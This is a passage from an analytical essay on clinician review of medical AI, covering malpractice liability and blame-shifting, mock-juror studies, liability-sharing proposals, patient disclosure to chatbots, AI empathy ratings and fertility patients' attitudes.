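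Many doctors accept this responsibility, and Parsons and Rodman count it among the duties that doctors must keep. One physician in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) describes a prescribing decision as "still 100% on me". A speaker on a panel covered by Medical Economics said that physicians who use AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", but added that developers must tell them exactly what the tools can do.

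A clinician can be responsible for a patient's care without checking every AI output. The director of a hospital laboratory is responsible for its blood tests but doesn't repeat each one. A clinician could take responsibility for an AI screening service in the same way, by deciding which patients it is suitable for, auditing its results and stopping its use if the results get worse.

### Clinicians as "final guarantors"

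*Clinician in the loop*, a *BMJ* analysis (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), argues that clinicians can't bear the responsibility that case-by-case review gives them. In its example, an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the AI's answer, the patient may get unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document their reasons and reassure the patient, and they may be liable for the delay if the nodule turns out to be cancer.

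The analysis states that the FDA, the EU and WHO all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. That is stricter than Article 14 or WHO's 2021 guidance requires, but the objection to requiring approval applies to any hospital that does so. The rule makes clinicians, who already work at the limits of their time and attention, the "final guarantors" of software they can't inspect. It assumes that they can reliably catch the software's errors while also caring for patients, and the experiments with planted errors give good reason to doubt that.

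The objection that clinicians cannot inspect the software is stronger for risk scores than for images they can read themselves. The endocrinologist has seen the nodule and can judge it without knowing how the AI works. An emergency doctor who receives a risk score calculated from a long list of measurements has no comparable way to check it.

A defender of review could also reply that a doctor is negligent only if a reasonably careful doctor would have acted differently, so an honest mistake after a proper check should not lead to liability. Whether this standard protects doctors in practice depends on how juries judge a proper check.

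### How review can shift blame without reducing errors

Toro-Tobon and colleagues also argue that case-by-case review moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. A clinician who approves every AI diagnosis corrects no errors, but the clinician's signature is on each wrong one, so the developer can say that the clinician made the decision.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama about a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The court did not hold the software developer liable because the developer's licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A single ruling on one contract doesn't settle the law elsewhere, but it gives other developers a reason to write the same clause.

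If lawsuits over AI errors mostly target clinicians, developers have less financial reason to find faults in their software, which can leave more errors in place. A developer who fixes a fault prevents the same mistake in every hospital that uses the software, while a clinician can correct it only for one patient at a time.

The public seems to see physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, according to Johns Hopkins researchers in Bettelheim (2026), *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. They say people assume the operator controls the technology, so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

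Shifting responsibility to the clinician is unfair only if the clinician could not reasonably have caught the error. A physician who accepts a diagnosis based on a test the patient never had could have caught the error by checking the notes. The AMA gives a harder example, in which an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results and the physician cannot verify what data it used.

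*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested where blame goes when people can't assign it to the AI. The researchers asked 199 American adults to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, such as a fake kidnapping in which scammers used an AI-cloned voice. The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. They were then told that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and were asked to divide the fault again.

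At first, 36% of participants put some of the blame on the AI. When they had to reassign that blame, they gave part of it to the user or the victim, rather than all of it to the company, in 27% to 73% of the relevant answers, depending on the method of calculation. A clinician is in roughly the user's position, so the result supports the charge of blame-shifting. But the cases did not involve medical diagnosis, and jurors might treat a trained professional differently from a chatbot user.

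### Mock jurors and treatment advice

Legal scholars once expected the law to discourage doctors from following AI, at least when it recommended unusual treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

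Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added German adults and German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. The average ratings, arranged by the dose the patient received, were:

| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
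|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' rating of 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint.)

In the first study, following the AI's advice raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the patient received. A doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice scored lower than one who gave an unusual dose on its advice. Rejecting unusual advice therefore gave doctors no legal protection, contrary to what the scholars had expected.

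Tobia and colleagues predicted that this effect would grow as medical AI became more common. Three years later, the effect among American adults was only about a third as large, at 0.42 points. The two studies recruited people through different companies, so attitudes may have changed less than this difference suggests. The German physicians clearly favoured the AI only when the patient received the unusual dose. Their ratings were high throughout, so courts that rely on medical experts may be more lenient towards doctors, whatever the AI recommended.

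### Mock jurors and missed diagnoses

Two American experiments dealt with diagnosis itself. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 members of the public judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and one who had missed signs of lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants knew how often the AI was wrong.

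For the brain bleed, the share who sided with the patient was:

| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI in the case | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

Disagreement with the AI hurt radiologists' legal defense much more than agreement helped it. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the disease, according to Bettelheim. Participants who knew the AI's error rate were more lenient towards radiologists who had disagreed with it. A doctor's lawyer could cite that rate in court if the developer or hospital had measured it.

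The team's second experiment tested whether a radiologist's workflow affects the verdict. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports results from 282 people who read about a radiologist dismissing a correct AI alert about a brain bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already visible, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did.

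The patient was hurt just as badly in both versions, and the second reading missed the bleed. Jurors may still have been right to judge the two radiologists differently, because negligence depends on how much care the doctor took, and the radiologist who read the scan twice took more. But the earlier experiments did not show that answering before seeing the AI makes the final diagnosis more accurate. A hospital that adopted double reading to avoid lawsuits might therefore pay for more of its radiologists' time and still miss as many bleeds.

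Participants in these experiments read short summaries and gave individual opinions, while real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate. Most malpractice claims settle before a verdict, although lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. The radiology cases included only correct AI alerts, so they don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false one.

### Why liability encourages clinicians to defer

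A doctor who wrongly overrules the AI may face a jury that knows the software found the disease, while correctly overruling it brings no legal benefit because the patient has no reason to sue. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, where a patient's lawyer could look for them.

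The risk of a lawsuit can lead a doctor to order a biopsy that isn't worthwhile for the patient. Suppose an AI flags a thyroid nodule, and the endocrinologist, after seeing the alert, puts the chance of cancer at 0.5%. Using invented figures, a biopsy does the patient $1,000 of harm, counting money, pain and worry, and a late cancer diagnosis does $50,000 of harm. The biopsy is then worthwhile only if the chance of cancer is above 2%. Over 200 such patients, biopsies would do $200,000 of harm and prevent one late diagnosis, so the doctor should override the alert. But the doctor bears none of that harm and might be sued over the one cancer.

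Bernstein calls this "defensive medicine", and it mostly pushes clinicians toward more testing. If the AI classifies a scan as normal but the doctor suspects disease, another test is again the legally safer choice. Liability therefore encourages clinicians to accept the AI's positive results more readily than its negative ones, so they miss less disease but raise more false alarms.

Legal pressure to defer to the AI could sometimes help patients, since clinicians who overrule an accurate AI are often wrong, as in the study of ear images. But the purpose of requiring review is to correct the AI's errors, and a reviewer who is afraid to disagree is less likely to do that.

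*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* reports the legal concerns of ten physicians, all of whom worried that relying on AI without thinking critically could count as negligence. One was unsure how documenting the decision to accept or reject the AI's advice would affect their liability. A doctor who is unsure about liability may well order another test or ask a colleague, which adds cost whether or not it helps the patient.

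### Proposals for sharing responsibility

Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible for the AI's mistakes. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

The AMA's October 2026 liability brief would divide responsibility according to "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm". Developers would answer for the design of the software, hospitals for where and how they use it, and physicians for the judgment they can meaningfully exercise. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the plan also targets indemnification clauses, in which a customer agrees to cover the vendor's legal losses.

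This division puts responsibility on whoever can prevent the error, but it may be hard to apply. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out that it is difficult to prove what caused a mistake when nobody can see how the software reached its answer. The doctor's decision is in the medical record, so a patient's lawyer may find it easier to sue the doctor even if the developer is more at fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, should reduce this problem. It makes developers liable for harm from defective software even if nobody proves they were careless, and it lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

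In November 2026 the AMA went further and called for laws to shield physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it harms a patient. Where a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation or the vendor to be responsible for the product's errors. This is fair to a doctor who had no choice about the software, though the AMA also has an interest in protecting its members. The shield could make doctors defer to AI more if it covers those who follow a wrong alert but not those who overrule a correct one, because following the AI would then be even safer for them legally.

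The Cicero bill would make the licensed company responsible for its AI's care, so patients would know which company to sue and no clinician would take the blame for decisions that software made. However, the bill would cap some damages for companies in its trial scheme, so patients might recover less. Regulators would also need a two-thirds vote of an advisory board appointed by the governor before they could materially restrict what AI providers do.

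Any rule for dividing fault also has to cover cases where one party can't pay. Suppose a patient loses $100,000, and a jury finds the developer 70% at fault, the hospital 20% and the clinician 10%. Under proportionate liability, each pays only its share, so if the developer is bankrupt, the patient receives $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $100,000 from any of the three. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care.

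Joint and several liability protects the patient best, but a clinician who was 10% at fault could have to pay for the developer's mistake. The AMA has proposed requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, which would make developers more likely to be able to pay their own share.

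## What the doctor-patient relationship adds

Insurance can compensate a patient for a wrong diagnosis, but the patient still has to decide what to do about the illness. Some defenders of oversight would want a doctor involved at that point even if the AI never made a mistake. They make four separate claims:

- Patients disclose more to a doctor they trust.
- A doctor fits the diagnosis and treatment to what the patient values.
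- Someone must own the decision and answer for its outcome.
- Being cared for by a person has value in itself.

Experiments can test the first claim and part of the second. The last is a moral claim, and it could be true even if AI gave every patient better advice than a doctor would.

### What patients tell doctors and chatbots

An AI that takes a medical history depends on what the patient says, unlike one that reads X-rays. If patients tell the AI less than they would tell a doctor, it has less information to use, however well it reasons.

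Moritz Reis and colleagues asked 500 people to write reports of unusual headaches and flu-like symptoms. According to the University of Würzburg, participants who believed a chatbot would read their reports wrote descriptions that were less suitable for judging urgency than those who believed a doctor would. Reports averaged 228 characters for a chatbot and 255 for a doctor (Mishra, 2026, *Incomplete Symptom Reporting to AI May Affect Health Assessments, Study Suggests*). Better design might close this gap. SciTechDaily reports that the researchers want chatbots to show users an example of a detailed report and ask about anything missing.

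People may also be less willing to tell a chatbot sensitive facts than to tell a doctor. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with a doctor in person, 4.23 with a doctor by text and 3.85 with a chatbot. The difference between the two text versions could be due to chance, so typing may reduce disclosure as much as talking to a machine does. That comparison is even less informative because many people in the doctor-by-text group thought they had chatted with a machine.

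Other studies, however, suggest that people are sometimes more open with a machine. *Disclosure is not destigmatization* describes one in which military service members reported more mental health symptoms to a virtual interviewer than in their standard post-deployment assessment. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) summarises another, in which people who believed their interviewer was fully automated were less afraid to disclose and showed sadness more intensely. Shame is a likely reason. *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians* notes that patients with stigmatised conditions such as HIV may withhold facts from a doctor or lie. Latin American health professionals quoted in *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* expected patients to be franker with a chatbot, partly because relatives often sit in on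 appointments.

Both sets of results could be right. People may put less effort into describing a headache to a machine, but find it easier to tell it something embarrassing. None of these experiments involved a doctor the patient already knew and trusted, so they don't really test what defenders of the relationship claim.

Patients also leave a lot unsaid in ordinary appointments. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* cites a study of 35 consultations in British general practice in which only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss. The others often left out worries about a possible diagnosis or facts about their social circumstances.

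A clinic could try to combine the benefits of chatbots and doctors by having patients talk to a chatbot first and passing their answers to the doctor. But patients who know the doctor will read their answers may be no franker than they are in person. They also have a reason to be careful with chatbots, which may not be bound by a doctor's duty of confidentiality. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examines how ChatGPT's memory feature handles health details after a conversation ends.

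### Fitting the treatment to the patient

The physician Andrew Parsons writes in *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (The Conversation, 2026) that a correct diagnosis is only half of a doctor's job, and the other half is deciding what to do about it. That decision often has no single right answer. Two men might have the same slow-growing prostate cancer. One would risk incontinence from surgery to be rid of it, while the other would rather live with the cancer and have regular tests. An AI given only the biopsy result can't determine which of them should have surgery.

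Parsons and Adam Rodman develop this argument in their October 2026 commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to UVA Research News, they point out that patients often differ from clinical trial participants in their other illnesses, circumstances or goals, and conclude that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine".

This shows that someone has to find out what the patient wants, but a chatbot could ask too, usually without time pressure. AI's good results on treatment advice don't show whether it accounts for patients' wishes, because tests usually compare the advice with a plan that experts have agreed on. An AI could match that plan perfectly and still recommend surgery to the man who doesn't want it.

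There is some evidence that specialists give better individual advice. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Models Provide Reliable Medical Counselling to Fertility Patients?*, Alcalay, Weissman and colleagues (2025) found that experienced fertility specialists answered complex clinical questions more accurately than generative AI models. But models have improved quickly since then, and an accurate answer may still not suit the patient. Parsons and Rodman's commentary is an argument about what doctors should do, and doctors can't take account of worries their patients never mention.

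### Owning the decision

Parsons and Rodman's main claim is that the clinician's lasting role is accountability, which they define as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows". They give two reasons to think accountability improves decisions. The first is that a clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that bears no consequences. The second is that a clinician who expects to see the patient again will consider which choices would preserve the relationship if the outcome were bad.

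Arguments based on the doctor-patient relationship add the condition that the clinician must still reason about the decision and have a stake in its outcome. A doctor who signs off a hundred AI diagnoses an hour would not meet this condition.

A doctor with something to lose can also make worse decisions, such as ordering an unnecessary biopsy for fear of a lawsuit. The doctor's stake also differs from the patient's, since only the patient has to live with the side effects of treatment. Parsons and Rodman's reasons are plausible, but nobody has shown that an accountable doctor makes better treatment decisions than an accurate AI.

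The AMA's plan to divide liability among physicians, developers and hospitals may be a fair way to share the cost of an error. But a patient whose treatment has failed also needs to go back to a doctor who will explain what happened and change the treatment.

### Care from a person

Patients interviewed for *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care* said that nothing could replace human contact for personal conversation, emotional support and vital decisions. One argument for their view is that an AI can produce exactly the right words for a frightened patient without sympathising, because it has no feelings to share and no wish to relieve anyone's suffering.

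In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) tested whether people choose empathy from a human or an AI when they know which is replying. Participants imagined events such as the sudden death of their father, then picked a sympathetic message from a deck labelled "human" or one labelled "AI". In the first three experiments, they chose the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI's messages as more empathetic and said they felt more heard by them.

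Many people therefore seem to want something from a human message besides well-chosen words. But the preference was modest, with about four in ten choices going to the AI. The human messages also came from strangers, such as student research assistants, and patients might choose a message more often if it came from a doctor they had known for years.

Some writers think the argument from feelings sets too high a standard. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that empathy in health care usually means understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which an AI can plausibly do. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that people's attitudes to AI can change, and that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on what the recipient thinks of its source. These are good reasons to accept that comfort from a chatbot can be worth having, but a patient who has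 only a chatbot may still have lost something.

### What ratings of empathy measure

When people don't know who wrote a reply, they often rate AI's replies as more empathetic than clinicians'. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies, and in 13 of them the AI's replies received significantly higher empathy ratings. The average advantage was equal to about two points on a ten-point scale. In the best-known study, by Ayers and colleagues, clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers to questions from an online forum as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of physicians' answers, according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*.

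Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, reused some of those answers to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the supposed author. They recruited American adults online and told some of them the wrong author. The average empathy ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| | Reader believed a doctor wrote it | Reader believed a chatbot wrote it |
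|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's answer | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor's answer | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The chatbot's words raised the rating by about a point, and a doctor's name by about a third of a point. Coders who didn't know who wrote each answer found that the chatbot's answers offered more reassurance, acknowledged the patient's feelings more, and seemed less rushed. Length probably helps too, since *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that longer responses are rated as more compassionate.

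These ratings measure how caring a text seems to a reader, not whether patients felt cared for during an illness, told their doctor more or got better. Howcroft and colleagues note that the raters were standing in for the patients who had asked the questions, and that 14 of the 15 studies used unvalidated scales. All the ratings were of text, so they couldn't reflect a doctor's tone of voice or whether the doctor stayed in the room. Four of the studies used doctors' replies to strangers on Reddit, which are probably shorter and less personal than what the same doctors would say to their own patients.

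Still, the results are too consistent to dismiss. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that readers rated AI's responses as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders. In other experiments, AI's responses were still rated higher when readers knew which ones AI had written. AI could reasonably help busy doctors write kinder messages. The chatbot's answers received the highest rating in the table when readers believed a doctor had written them, but a clinic that let patients believe this would be deceiving them. Ruben and colleagues consider it an ethical imperative to tell patients when AI wrote the answer.

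### Trust in doctors who use AI

Patients may trust a doctor less when told that the doctor uses AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults an invented advertisement for a family doctor. When it mentioned that the doctor used AI for diagnosis, the average rating for trustworthiness fell from 3.88 to 3.62 out of 5, and willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.16. Even mentioning AI for administrative work lowered the ratings.

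These effects are small, and people judging an advertisement have little other information. In the interview study *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said that their opinion of their doctor would not change if the doctor used AI. Long relationships contributed to this trust, so they may make patients more willing to accept AI.

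How the doctor uses the AI also affects trust. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked members of the German public to imagine four appointments with an eye doctor. In the first experiment, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features of the images and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. In the second, this difference disappeared if the doctor examined the images before looking at the AI's output. Willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not differ significantly in either experiment.

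Patients increasingly bring their own AI diagnosis to the appointment. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* found that people whose AI agreed with their doctor tended to trust the doctor more. Disagreements were uncommon, and most people who had one asked for an explanation or saw another doctor. But MDLinx's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* describes an experiment in which people became less certain when an AI disagreed with the doctor, especially if they thought machines were more accurate than humans. A doctor who can explain why the AI might be wrong, or admit that it might be right, is more likely to keep the patient's trust.

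### What fertility patients want

Fertility patients make a sharp distinction between AI that helps staff and AI that works alone. UCD's *Patient perceptions on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in fertility treatment* (2025) summarises a University College Dublin survey with 206 responses from patients in treatment:

| Use of AI | Comfortable | Not comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Assisting an embryologist | 74% | – |
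| Administrative tasks | 69% | – |
| Assisting with clinical decisions | 67% | – |
| AI alone selecting embryos | – | 93.1% |
| AI alone selecting sperm for injection | – | 90.2% |
| AI alone analysing semen | – | 89.2% |
| AI alone reporting an ultrasound scan | – | 84.5% |

Patients hoped AI would assist staff, save time and reduce errors. They feared it would replace people and remove empathy from care, and they wanted someone to monitor it. Men were more comfortable than women with AI working alone to select embryos or sperm and to analyse semen.

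Nearly as many patients objected to AI alone analysing semen as to AI alone choosing an embryo. Concerns about values or empathy don't easily explain the objection to semen analysis, because counting sperm involves neither. Many patients may not have known how well the software works, since 56% said they did not know whether AI could improve outcomes. The published questions also don't cover having software count the sperm unchecked and a doctor then explain the result and discuss treatment.

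Other surveys show similar caution. Chang cites a survey of 200 fertility patients in which 55% supported AI in medicine but only 46% trusted reproductive care informed by AI. The patients also wanted to know why an AI had ranked one embryo above another. A patient in *Two sides of the same algorithm* wanted the embryologist's final opinion as well as the AI's, for reassurance. But attitudes may differ between countries. *Patient perceptions of AI in fertility treatments* (Di Biase, Montiveros et al., 2025) reports high acceptance of AI for assessing eggs among patients in Argentina, despite concerns about its accuracy.

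### A couple deciding whether to try again

A hypothetical couple has had two failed IVF cycles, and the woman is 41. An AI estimates that a third cycle, which would cost $15,000, has an 8% chance of giving them a baby. If the chance stayed the same for each cycle, three more cycles would give them a 22% chance in total and cost up to $45,000.

The couple meet their doctor, who asks how the last cycle went. They admit they got some of the hormone injections wrong and were too embarrassed to tell the clinic. The AI had treated the small number of eggs as a sign that her ovaries responded poorly. Once the record is corrected, its estimate rises to 12%. This mistake is realistic, since *Artificial Intelligence in Reproductive Medicine* lists wrongly given injections among the reasons treatment fails.

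Even with the new figure, they still have to decide whether to try again. She says she would always regret not trying. He dreads another failure and does not want to borrow money. After talking it over, they agree to one more cycle and to stop if it fails. Another couple with the same 12% chance might choose donor eggs or decide they have had enough. Many couples do stop. *Artificial Intelligence in Reproductive Medicine* cites a German analysis of more than 122,000 courses of treatment, 62.7% of which ended without a child.

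The doctor supports their plan, says she would advise against a fourth cycle, and arranges to see them on the day of the result. If the cycle fails, they will hear the news from someone who knows why they tried and can discuss whether her advice was wrong.

A chatbot could have done some of this, though it could not have taken responsibility for the advice. It could have asked about the injections, and the couple might have confessed sooner to software that couldn't judge them. It could also have explained the odds at midnight, when they were lying awake. The clinic earns money from another cycle, so a doctor's encouragement is not always impartial, and an unwelcome estimate from software could protect a couple from false hope.

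The doctor corrected one of the facts that went into the AI's calculation. She did not check the calculation itself, and she probably could not have improved it by intuition. The correction matters only if it could change the decision. A couple who would try again at any chance above 5% would make the same choice at 8% as at 12%.

### Patients who have no doctor

All four claims assume the patient can see a doctor. Where doctors are scarce, a rule requiring one may leave people with no diagnosis. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that ChatGPT receives more than 40 million healthcare questions a day. In a British poll for a fertility company, 33% of adults said they would ask AI for fertility advice before speaking to a professional, according to MadeForMums' *More than half of Brits would use AI for fertility advice*.

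In a hypothetical district, 1,000 people need a diagnosis and the doctors have time for 400. If the doctors are right 85% of the time, 340 people get a correct diagnosis and 600 get none. If those 600 can use an AI that is right only 60% of the time, another 360 people get a correct diagnosis. The AI is much less accurate than the doctors, but it more than doubles the number of correct diagnoses, from 340 to 700.

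It also gives 240 people a wrong one. A seriously ill person whom the AI falsely reassures may be worse off than one who knows they still need help. People who type in their own symptoms may also get less from a chatbot than its test scores suggest. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* describes a study in which the chatbot might be able to identify the problem, but people who used it could end up no closer to the answer.

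These are reasons to choose carefully which tasks to give the AI and to give patients a route to a doctor when the AI's diagnosis is uncertain or the illness is serious, but they don't justify requiring a doctor for every diagnosis where doctors are scarce. In the Bangladeshi eye clinic, letting software clear healthy patients gave the specialists more time for people with eye disease. The professionals in *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* saw chatbots as a way into formal care for people who would otherwise stay away.

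### Whether the doctor must check every AI output

Most of what the doctor-patient relationship offers does not depend on the doctor reviewing each AI diagnosis. Doctors need time and the patient's trust to hear what the patient would rather not say. Fitting the treatment to the patient requires understanding the AI's result and how often such results are wrong, but not repeating the analysis. Doctors can also comfort patients without knowing how the software read the scan.

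Checking AI outputs can also take time away from patients. Suppose each patient has a 20-minute appointment and five AI outputs that take a minute each to review. The doctor can either spend five minutes less talking to each patient or see 19 patients in an eight-hour day instead of 24.

Ownership of a decision is the best argument for review, because Parsons and Rodman say it is real only if the clinician still reasons about that decision. But a decision usually rests on many software outputs. The fertility doctor reasoned carefully about whether the couple should try again, while relying on software for follicle measurements and sperm counts. She would need to look more closely when a result didn't fit what she knew about the couple, or before an irreversible step such as discarding their last embryo.

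The study by Schaffernak and colleagues gives some support to a stricter rule, since people trusted a diagnostic AI more when the doctor had looked at the images first. But in experiments, giving their own answer first has not made doctors' final diagnoses more accurate, so this step might reassure patients without protecting them. In every version of the study, the doctor also reviewed the AI's output, so it can't show how patients would react to a doctor who told them that software alone had read the scan, how often it was wrong, and that the doctor was still responsible for their care.

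Some of those patients would still ask the doctor to look at the scan. A doctor who is answerable to them should be able to open it and check. Checking only on request would take far less time than checking every scan.
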